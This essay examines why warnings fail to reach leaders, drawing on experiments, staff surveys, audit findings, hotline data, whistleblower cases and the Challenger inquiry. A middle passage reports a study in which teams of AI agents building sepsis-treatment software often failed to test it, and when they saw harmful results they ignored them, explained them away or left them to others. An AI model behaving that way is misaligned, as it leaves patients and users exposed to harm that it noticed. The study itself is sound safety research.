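Some of the same researchers also studied the people who receive bad news, and called their tendency to ignore or overrule it the "deaf effect". *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) found that decision makers in a role-play were willing to pull back from a failing project if they saw the message as relevant. A doctoral dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, combined three laboratory experiments with a case study. It found that decision makers tended to treat the report as irrelevant, and to ignore or overrule it, when the reporter lacked credibility and the risk of failure seemed low. An illusion of control and a highly political setting made this more likely. In the experiment in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology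 Project Escalation* (2014), people also ignored bad news from someone whose job didn't include reporting it.

Discounting an unreliable source is often sensible. But on this evidence, a project manager is likely to give less attention to the mechanic who changes seals every thirty hours than to a safety engineer who makes the same point, because the mechanic has no official role in judging the design. This is an argument for having people like NASA's Technical Authorities, whose job is to object.

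Leaders may also hear the news, believe it and spend more on the project. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, a separate idea from escalating a problem to a superior. In a 1976 experiment, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial officer. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development. The rest learned that somebody else had already chosen. All the students then read five years of results for the chosen division, either good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, against roughly $9 million in the other groups.

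Staw thought the students who had picked the division themselves gave it more money to justify their choice. But those students presumably thought they had picked the better division, while students who inherited the choice had no such opinion. Some of the extra money may therefore reflect an honest belief that the division would recover. The experiment can't fully separate the two motives. The difference hardly matters for a programme's design, because either motive makes the person who approved the gearbox a poor choice to decide alone whether to scrap it. In a British government programme, that person is usually the senior responsible owner (SRO).

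### Lucky escapes

People may not report a near miss because they don't see it as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure or a near miss, where chance had helped to avert failure. Both groups rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the one who failed, so their ratings depended largely on luck.

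In a second set of experiments, only some participants learned about past near misses before making a risky decision. In one version, students were paid to run the daily operations of a vehicle whose wheels might be damaged. Participants who knew of near misses chose the riskier option more often, because the risk felt lower to them.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether it could be rational to feel safer after several narrow escapes, if they show that the danger was smaller than expected. Suppose engineers put the chance of the gearbox bearing seizing on a hot flight at 10%, and the helicopter then makes three hot flights without trouble. These flights are weak evidence of a lower risk, because a helicopter with a 10% risk on each flight would get through all three 73% of the time. If the 10% comes from ten seizures in a hundred rig runs, adding the flights lowers the estimate to ten in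 103, or 9.7%. If it comes from one seizure in ten runs, the estimate falls to one in thirteen, or 7.7%. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that their participants felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. A project manager who feels safer in this way can put the correct figure in her status report and still approve the flight.

People can also see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimated the danger and took more risks when they saw near misses as disasters that did not occur. In three other studies, subtle reminders about caution, accountability or the importance of the project led MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's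 tragedies* reports that NASA also catalogued near misses better when its leaders strengthened the safety climate and emphasised the importance of projects, although those leaders may also have changed other things.

### Work divided among many

When several people could act, each may leave it to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, where one of them appeared to have a seizure. Of those who thought that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The victim may still have been about as likely to get help in the larger group, because if five people each act independently with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Extra witnesses make a warning less likely only if the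 fall in each person's willingness to act outweighs the increase in their number.

In a recent experiment, a team of AI agents, which are language models that can write files and run programs, did worse than a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. One job was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them had sepsis, the agents could not meet both goals.

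Teams of agents gave up more safety than a single agent did. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

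Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. On average, an agent in an ordinary team noticed harm in only 27% of the sepsis runs. Agents who did notice were also less likely than a single agent to attempt a fix, and more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Once the researchers allowed for testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to four. This strongly supports diffusion of responsibility on that task, though they caution that they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

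They also tried several remedies. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points of each task's safety score.

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

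On the sepsis task, the group chat helped two models a good deal and two others hardly at all. Naming a safety lead worked well on that task, but added almost nothing on the recommender unless the team also had a written specification. Another arrangement, similar to an ordinary escalation policy, required any coder with a safety concern to refer it to the project manager, but this did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The safety lead, by contrast, was told to check the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code.

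These agents have no careers to protect, and coders in the ordinary team could not message each other, so the results show that dividing up the work can be enough to stop anyone checking the whole, even without fear or ambition. In a human organisation, an engineer may likewise do her own part correctly and never see the complete gearbox run. The sizes of the gaps don't transfer to human teams, because all the models came from one company and each team used nine copies of the same model. The agents may also treat their instructions as the limits of their job because their developers trained them to follow instructions closely, whereas a human engineer might visit the test rig out of curiosity.

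### What the laboratory leaves out

The students in Reitzig and Maciejovsky's experiment could earn between €10 and €25. In the software role-plays, nobody risked a job, and nobody could be hurt if a participant kept quiet. These low stakes could bias the results in either direction. A real engineer has more to fear from her manager than a student does, but she also has a professional duty to report risks and may know the test pilot.

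Most participants in the role-plays only said what they would do, and the invented scenario told them that the project was in trouble. An engineer with three hot runs out of eleven has to work that out first, and the five people who had each noticed one odd sign never did. Experiments that begin by giving participants the bad news therefore miss the warnings that fail because nobody has yet recognised the problem.

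Many participants were students, and the results can depend on which students take part. In a pilot, Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that engineering and science undergraduates passed more ideas upward when they had more superiors, as economists had predicted. But the number of superiors had no significant effect on the sixty students in the main experiment. The near-miss ratings are more convincing because NASA staff and students gave much the same answers.

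Laboratory hierarchies also last only an hour or so, whereas an engineer and her team lead may work together for ten years. In that time she learns what happened to the last person who raised a problem, but the two may come to trust each other enough that a private conversation can replace a formal report. Someone who hesitates before giving a friend bad news still gives it, while a manager can withhold a test note until the production line is running.

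## Surveys of staff, project records and hotline data

Researchers can't plant a design flaw in a working helicopter programme to see who reports it, so they ask staff what they have kept to themselves, compare official project ratings with an outsider's view, or count hotline reports. Unlike most participants in the experiments, the people they study have careers to protect. But these studies don't randomly assign who gets bad news, so it is harder to tell what causes what.

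### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, recruited 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes and interviewed each for 25 to 45 minutes. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up about concerns in their current job.

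The 85% figure is the share of employees who had kept quiet about a concern at least once, not the share of concerns that went unreported. Suppose each employee had ten concerns and was equally likely to keep quiet about each one, independently of the others. A 17% chance of keeping quiet each time would be enough to produce the 85% figure. With three concerns each, the chance would have to be 47%, and with fifty it would be under 4%. The figure is therefore consistent with a workplace where staff hide about half of their concerns and with one where they report nearly all of them. The interviewees were also volunteers who knew the subject in advance, and people who had kept quiet about something may have been more likely to take part.

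The interviewers sorted the reasons into eight groups. Most people gave more than one.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A hierarchy or culture closed to criticism | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that it would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
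| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

The order of these reasons doesn't mean much, since the counts for fear of a label and fear of punishment differ by only three people. But a rule against retaliation would leave many of the reasons in place. A new engineer could still think that she is too junior to have an opinion, or that nobody would act on it.

Some of the 40 could speak up only about certain subjects. Most of these were comfortable raising a problem with a particular task or project, but not one with the organisation as a whole. If the gearbox engineer followed this pattern, she would report the hot bearing but not her view that the test schedule is too short to find the cause, and the leader would go on approving the schedule.

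Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to raise it. Unlike the five people who each notice one odd sign and never compare notes, these colleagues had often talked to each other, and some had learned from those conversations what happened to people who complained. Milliken et al. relied only on the interviewees' accounts of what their colleagues thought, but counted an answer only if the interviewee gave some evidence for it.

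### Unspoken rules about the boss

Some employees keep quiet without having had a bad experience. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of the beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. The first study used interviews at a large corporation, with 190 people according to the website Business Psychology, and found that employees were reluctant to make even suggestions that would help the company.

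A summary on a personal blog, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five beliefs that helped to explain silence:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done, so criticising it means criticising the boss.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up is bad for a career.

An engineer with three hot runs out of eleven and a guess about the oil would stay silent if they believed they needed solid data before speaking up. NASA's requirements for a Formal Dissent would have the same effect. Staff who think it improper to go over their boss's head may not use any independent channel, even if they know the hotline number.

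According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson found that people sometimes feel no sharp fear, only a sense that speaking up would be out of place. A staff survey with the question "Are you afraid to raise concerns?" would miss them. These beliefs also seem hard to shift. In the Harvard dissertation *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) found that they stayed generally stable when people felt anger or fear.

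Psychological safety is the belief that one can speak up without punishment or humiliation. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson found that teams with more of it did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for help and discussing mistakes. The influence may run both ways, since a team that discusses a mistake without harm has good reason to feel safe. In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), Detert and Burris found that staff spoke up more when their managers were more open, and that psychological safety helped explain this, but the effects were modest.

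*Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) found that leaders two to five levels above an employee also affected whether she spoke up. The study used 89 interviews in four units of a large American technology company. Detert and Treviño chose units that had scored high or low on the company's own survey about speaking up. The senior responsible owner (SRO) of the helicopter programme is four levels above the gearbox engineer, so the SRO's manner in a site meeting could influence a test note that the SRO will never see.

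Feeling powerless also keeps staff silent. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, in which this feeling played a key part in people's silence. A junior engineer might feel powerless because of rank alone, even with a kind manager.

### How often status reports mislead

In 2007 Snow, Keil and Wallace estimated how often software project managers bias their status reports. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the managers did so 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. This implies that more than 40% of reports were biased towards optimism, fewer than 20% were biased towards pessimism and 40% were unbiased.

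The magazine presents this as a finding from the records of 56 experienced project managers. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), who also wrote the magazine article, describe the same work more cautiously in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*. They trace the figure to research that grew out of a simulation model, which drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. They apply it only to high-risk IT projects and add that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown, so the 60% is better read as an estimate than as a count.

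If the proportions are roughly right, nearly one report in five is too pessimistic, perhaps because the manager hopes for more money or time. Applying the same discount to every report would therefore not correct them all. A manager may also misjudge the state of the project and write an inaccurate report without slanting it. MIT Sloan Management Review suggests that pessimists write the most accurate reports, because their pessimism tends to offset such errors.

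Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed 561 project managers about how they reported to the executive in charge. Managers were more likely to report selectively when the executive had more power or communicated poorly with them, and when they trusted the executive less. The executive's influence on the manager's career strongly predicted optimistic reports in particular. When a programme puts one senior person in charge so that somebody has the authority to solve problems, that authority also gives managers a reason to play the problems down. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that project managers also report to a project office, whose head acts as their mentor.

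*Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government systems, found more biased reporting on projects that were large or important or had few controls. A survey of about 250 members of state government project teams found that people with higher career ambitions or a greater taste for risk were more likely to misreport. Both results suggest that misreporting is more likely in high-risk development programmes, which are usually large and important and tend to attract ambitious people.

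These surveys depend on people admitting that they misled their bosses. Some won't, and others may not realise that they did, so the surveys probably miss some slanted reporting. Iacovou, Smith and Thompson (2005), in *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, partly avoided this problem by surveying both senders and recipients of reports. Both groups linked better reporting with better project outcomes. The recipients had no slanting to admit, but they may have remembered the reports of a successful project more favourably.

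### When auditors check the reports

Organisations that distrust their status reports often send in auditors. Keil and colleagues studied nine IT projects in one US state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's money by withdrawing its approval. They held 118 interviews with 95 people. When they chose the projects, the board rated eight green and one yellow.

Staff misreported on some of the projects despite the audits. They thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and didn't help the project, so they reported defensively. The auditors took this as deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the staff more defensive. The finding is more believable because the board sponsored the research and had no obvious interest in learning that its own scrutiny could make reports worse. But all nine projects had auditors, so the study can't show whether the reports would have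 been better or worse without them.

In a survey described in MIT Sloan Management Review, many auditors reported that executives played down or ignored their findings on troubled projects. The magazine also describes HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which worked very badly when it opened in October 2013. Outside consultants had given a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials reportedly had a briefing on it in April. Yet lawmakers said that as late as September, Congress was still hearing that the project was on track.

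### Official ratings and second opinions

US government agencies publish a risk rating for each major IT project on a website called the IT Dashboard. Each agency's chief information officer chooses its ratings. In its report *IT Dashboard* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted the ratings at eight agencies. Of 244 projects, 198 were rated low or moderately low risk, and only five were rated high or moderately high risk.

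Those figures alone don't show that the ratings were too generous, since most of the projects may have been fairly safe. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) independently assessed 95 projects that were mainly still in development. The auditors scored each project's risk documents from March 2015 together with performance data and earlier audits, then compared the result with the official rating for April. They found more risk than the official rating indicated in 60 cases, the same in 22 and less in 13.

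Much of the auditors' material came from the agencies themselves, so many of the risks were already in writing, but the top-level ratings didn't reflect them. One reason was that agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings that month, and at three agencies the rating process took longer than a month. Another was that seven agencies' processes did not focus on active risks. Some looked only at whether a project followed the agency's procedures for managing risk, so a project could earn a good rating for a well-kept risk register that listed many serious risks.

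Out-of-date ratings should sometimes overstate the risk and sometimes understate it, so they don't fully explain a split of 60 to 13. The agencies may have been too optimistic, but GAO would have found the same pattern if it had used a stricter scale. Three agencies disagreed with the auditors' recommendations and said their own ratings were adequate. But in a later dispute, the defence department agreed to revisit the ratings of programmes it had judged less risky than the auditors had, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon May Be Underestimating IT Investment Risks, GAO Says* (2021).

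Agencies may also have a financial reason to avoid a red rating. An opinion article in MeriTalk argues that a 2014 law encourages inflated ratings, because the government must stop development funding for a project that stays red for more than four quarters. Levitt and Snyder's model, in which the leader has to pay for news that could end a project, leads to the same prediction.

In Britain, the person accountable for a government project, its senior responsible owner (SRO), often rates it. NISTA's (2026) annual report on the government's major projects lists 29 of 189 projects as green, 109 as amber and 34 as red. SROs supply a rating every quarter, and NISTA replaces it with its own only if the project has had NISTA's active support or an independent review in the past six months. Australia relies more on independent ratings. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, 80.3% of the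 country's larger digital projects had an independent rating in 2025 and 18.3% were self-rated.

A second opinion can be wrong too, so the better test of a rating is what happened to the project afterwards. Even that would be hard to interpret, because projects rated red get help. An official told a UK parliamentary committee that 82% of red-rated projects given a follow-up review after 12 weeks had moved to amber or green by then. If those projects go on to succeed, the red rating may have been wrong, or the help may have saved them. The 82% figure is not enough to tell which, because the reviewers who recommended the improvements also decided whether to raise the rating. They made that decision after 12 weeks, whereas the average military project in the British portfolio is expected to take about 20 years.

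### Does a busy hotline mean a troubled company?

Boards often see hotline data as a count of calls, and a low count can reassure them even when staff leave most problems unreported. Suppose staff at one company come across 20 problems in a year and report half of them, while staff at another come across 40 and report a tenth. The first company's hotline gets ten reports and the second gets four, so a board that compared the counts would worry more about the first company, even though staff at the second came across twice as many problems.

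Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, supplied the data. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, they considered a hotline more active if more employees used it, their reports contained more information and management followed up more often. Companies with more active hotlines faced fewer lawsuits. Welch adds in NAVEX's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting* that companies with more reports were more profitable, paid less to settle lawsuits and had fewer whistleblowers going to regulators.

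Reverse causation is possible, because lawsuits may affect reporting. A company with several lawsuits may have lawyers who discourage written complaints, or staff who have concluded that nobody listens. Comparing this year's reports with later lawsuits reduces the problem, because a lawsuit can't affect reports made before it. Some of the problem remains, because a company with lawsuits this year is likely to have more next year.

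Timing also can't rule out a common cause. Suppose that well-run companies get ten reports and one lawsuit a year, and badly run ones get four reports and three lawsuits. Companies with more reports would then have fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports, because good management would explain both. A badly run company would not reduce its lawsuits by buying a better hotline.

Companies with more problems should have both more reports and more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits despite this bias, so the study is good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a bad sign in itself. In their summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) also write that a larger number of reports indicates an effort by management to get ahead of problems. That is plausible, but the correlation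 doesn't establish it.

The hotline evidence also relates only loosely to design risk. Stubben and Welch give theft, harassment and financial manipulation as examples of what people report, and a mechanic who keeps replacing a gearbox seal is unlikely to think of calling the same hotline about it. Some hotlines don't work. In a 2020 study, Soltes described disconnected phone lines, emails that bounced and a person who answered without knowing that the number was the company's hotline.

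### Thirty people who blew the whistle

Case studies give more detail about individuals. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, mainly using interviews and press reports, and recorded dozens of facts about it. They gave a range where the evidence was unclear.

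Of the 30 people, 15 made their first report inside their organisation and 15 made it outside. At least 25 made their last report to an outsider. Since only 15 had started outside, at least ten of those 25 had first reported internally, which gave someone in the organisation a chance to act.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including 20–30% who lost their jobs unfairly, and at least four received death threats. The researchers could establish what had discouraged people beforehand in only some cases. Thirteen of 18 had feared retaliation, and 12 of 17 had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Doubt was about as common as fear, as in the interviews with MBA students, where 25% cited futility and 22.5% cited punishment.

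These percentages do not describe whistleblowers in general, because the lists contain famous cases in which the person did get the information out. The sample leaves out cases in which a manager fixed a flaw after an engineer reported it, since these do not make the news. It also leaves out people who never reported anything, although Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what they could about colleagues who kept quiet. Only 20% of the cases concerned safety violations. Two of the 30 are John Barnett of Boeing and David Lochridge of OceanGate, so the sample is not fully independent of the court and accident records on those companies.

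Beri and Baker collected the cases to advise on a whistleblower office for the AI industry. They recommend rewards, anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. They expect whistleblowing to be a serious personal risk for AI staff, many of whom have very well-paid careers in a field where people know each other. They also suggest an advice service, since an employee may find it hard to judge whether a system is dangerous before anyone has released and used it. The gearbox engineer has the same difficulty, but at least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing.

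### When "someone knew"

The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethical standards, looked for early warning signs in several public failures, including the Grenfell Tower fire, the infected blood scandal and the Post Office's wrongful pursuit of its branch managers. Its report *When something goes wrong, it is often the case that 'someone knew'* (2025) lists recurring themes. Organisations did not act on concerns from staff or the public, learn from similar incidents or connect signs of a growing risk. Boards often lacked effective oversight of concerns, and the organisations tended to be defensive.

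The committee acknowledges the problem of hindsight, and its cases leave out warnings that were not followed by failure. Suppose that 50 programmes in 1,000 fail badly, and that somebody raised a concern in 45 of them. If somebody also raised a concern in 190 of the 950 programmes that went well, 19% of the programmes with a concern would have failed. If somebody raised one in 475 of the 950, the figure would be 9%. Inquiries can establish the 45, but not the number of successful programmes in which somebody raised a concern.

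The Committee on Standards in Public Life (CSPL) recommends judging leaders on how well they deal with problems rather than how effectively they make them go away. It also wants organisations to combine data from all their parts, including complaints from the public. In the helicopter programme, this could connect the stores' record of worn seals with the medical officer's notes on hot cabin floors. The combined data would still miss bearing temperatures that an engineer thought looked odd but never wrote down.

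## Inquiries into three NASA programmes: Challenger, Columbia and Starliner

An official inquiry can trace a single warning and establish who had it, on which day, and who decided not to pass it on, which surveys and audits can rarely do. NASA has had three large inquiries in forty years, into the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the Starliner capsule. It reorganised after each shuttle accident, so the later cases give a rough test of whether the earlier remedies lasted.

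### Eight years of warnings about a seal

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, concluded in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings and would very probably have waited if they had.

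NASA managed the shuttle in levels. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, was at the bottom and answered to project managers at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama, including Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project. They answered to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston, and he answered to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. Before each flight, every level certified to the one above that its part was ready.

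The warnings began with a pressure test in 1977, when the booster joint opened slightly where Thiokol's designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. In 1978 and 1979 his branch chief signed and sent two memos that Ray had drafted, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. In late 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, because the second O-ring might not work as a backup. Headquarters then signed a waiver so that flights could continue. Glynn Lunney, the programme manager at the time, had approved a paper that stated the danger, but he told the Commission he had assumed that the backup would work except in an extreme case.

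O-rings were coming back from flights burnt. After damage on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring that had never sealed in its joint lost 0.171 inches. The calculation had not allowed for a ring failing to seal. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, which bars flights until someone resolves the problem or justifies going ahead, but he waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. Aldrich and Moore didn't know about the constraint.

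Another warning was shortened as it passed up to headquarters. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and hot gas got past four of the main O-rings. Mulloy asked Thiokol for a full history of the damage and took the resulting 18-page analysis, which stated that cold made such leaks more likely, to a review at Marshall. By the headquarters review on 21 February, the analysis had been reduced to a single chart, which called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature.

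The programme's tracking systems could have caught the O-ring problem, since projects had to log every anomaly with Aldrich's office. But the booster project had decided that O-ring erosion was not an anomaly and did not log it. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system, while engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. It did not come up as an open constraint in the reviews for Challenger's last flight.

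Headquarters received one proper warning, on 19 August 1985, when managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every earlier case of damage. The managers recommended faster work on a solution and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that the history they presented was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but it also concluded that crucial information about the earlier damage never reached Moore. Both findings can be true only if the information went no further than Moore's staff. The briefing also bypassed Aldrich, because Marshall dealt directly with headquarters.

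### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and their colleagues in Florida arranged a telephone conference with Marshall. On a preliminary call at 5.45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle project manager, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz, who was on the same call, had heard only questions that needed looking into. He told the Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

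The main call began at 8.45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall was "appalled", but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA might have to wait until April for weather that warm. Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson used photographs and a sketch to argue against launching, but stopped when they saw that their arguments were having no effect. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. When they came back on the line, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

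Lund later said he had changed his mind because Thiokol normally had to satisfy Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that it wasn't, and he couldn't. Boisjoly had the same impression. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to him that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held the next morning.

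Boisjoly thought cold rubber was too stiff to seal quickly, but he had no figures to show it, and somebody on the call noted that a launch at 75°F had also leaked. The managers were comparing only flights with damage, which had occurred at a wide range of temperatures. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that the joints had suffered heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

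However, all four cold flights came after Thiokol and NASA had adopted a harsher leak test, which blew holes in the protective putty and probably caused some of the damage. The Commission's flight table makes it possible to allow for this by comparing only the fifteen flights that had the harsher test. Damage occurred on all four cold flights and two of the eleven warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the six damaged ones would be 6/15 × 5/14 × 4/13 × 3/12, or about 1 in 90. NASA and Thiokol already held nearly all the data before the accident, although this comparison is easier to think of in hindsight.

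At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that heavy seas were driving back the ships that would recover the boosters, so NASA might lose some parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that the written launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area but set no limit on joint temperature, so he regarded the seals as a matter for his own level, and as settled. Following the programme's escalation rule therefore meant telling Aldrich about a threat to the parachutes but not about a threat to the crew. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

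### Misconduct or routine

The Commission blamed Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems rather than pass them on, and Thiokol's managers for reversing their advice to please a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident in 1986, expecting to find wrongdoing, but concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the cause was mistake, not misconduct. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. Waivers sounded reckless in televised hearings, but at NASA they were a formal, documented procedure.

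Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something the design did not allow for, such as a burnt ring. They analyse it, set a limit on how much is tolerable, and fly again. When the shuttle returns, they come to expect burnt rings, and they compare the next one with the limit instead of the original design. Each step is reasonable given the previous one. In a passage of the book that Times Higher Education quotes, Vaughan argued that the attention to rule-breaking had hidden the more important fact that engineers and managers had together come to a view of the joint that let them carry on.

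Some of the Commission's evidence supports Vaughan's account. Mulloy ordered the full history of the damage in 1985, which a manager trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. Boisjoly testified that he too had a basis for being comfortable with flights in ordinary temperatures. But other evidence counts against her account. The Commission cited a specific NASA requirement to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, which nobody at Marshall met. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, had not come to see the damage as normal, and he opened a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!"

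The remedy depends on which account is right. If managers broke the rules, NASA needed to enforce them or replace the managers. If managers followed the rules while their standards slipped, stricter enforcement would have achieved little, and NASA needed someone outside the programme with the power to refuse a waiver.

### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. A safety officer who reviewed the records of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights counted 121 failures, about 1 in 25, though many of the failures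 were of new designs.

The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it is less than one in a million. But before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had made only 24 flights, all without a loss. At a risk of 1 in 100, that would happen 79% of the time, so the record gave managers no reason to doubt their own figure of 1 in 100,000.

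Feynman's numbers do not divide neatly into honest engineers and deluded managers. For the failure of a main engine, he reported four estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers thought the engine was about 33 times safer than Marshall's engineers did, so the answer a leader got would have depended on whose engineers they asked.

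Feynman also attacked the way officials reasoned about the O-rings. Gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a test ring failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Since the design did not allow for any crack, he wrote, there was no safety factor at all.

### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. On 1 February 2003, seventeen years after the Challenger accident, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth and another seven people died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. It was up to 27 inches long, according to NASA (2011), and it struck the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour.

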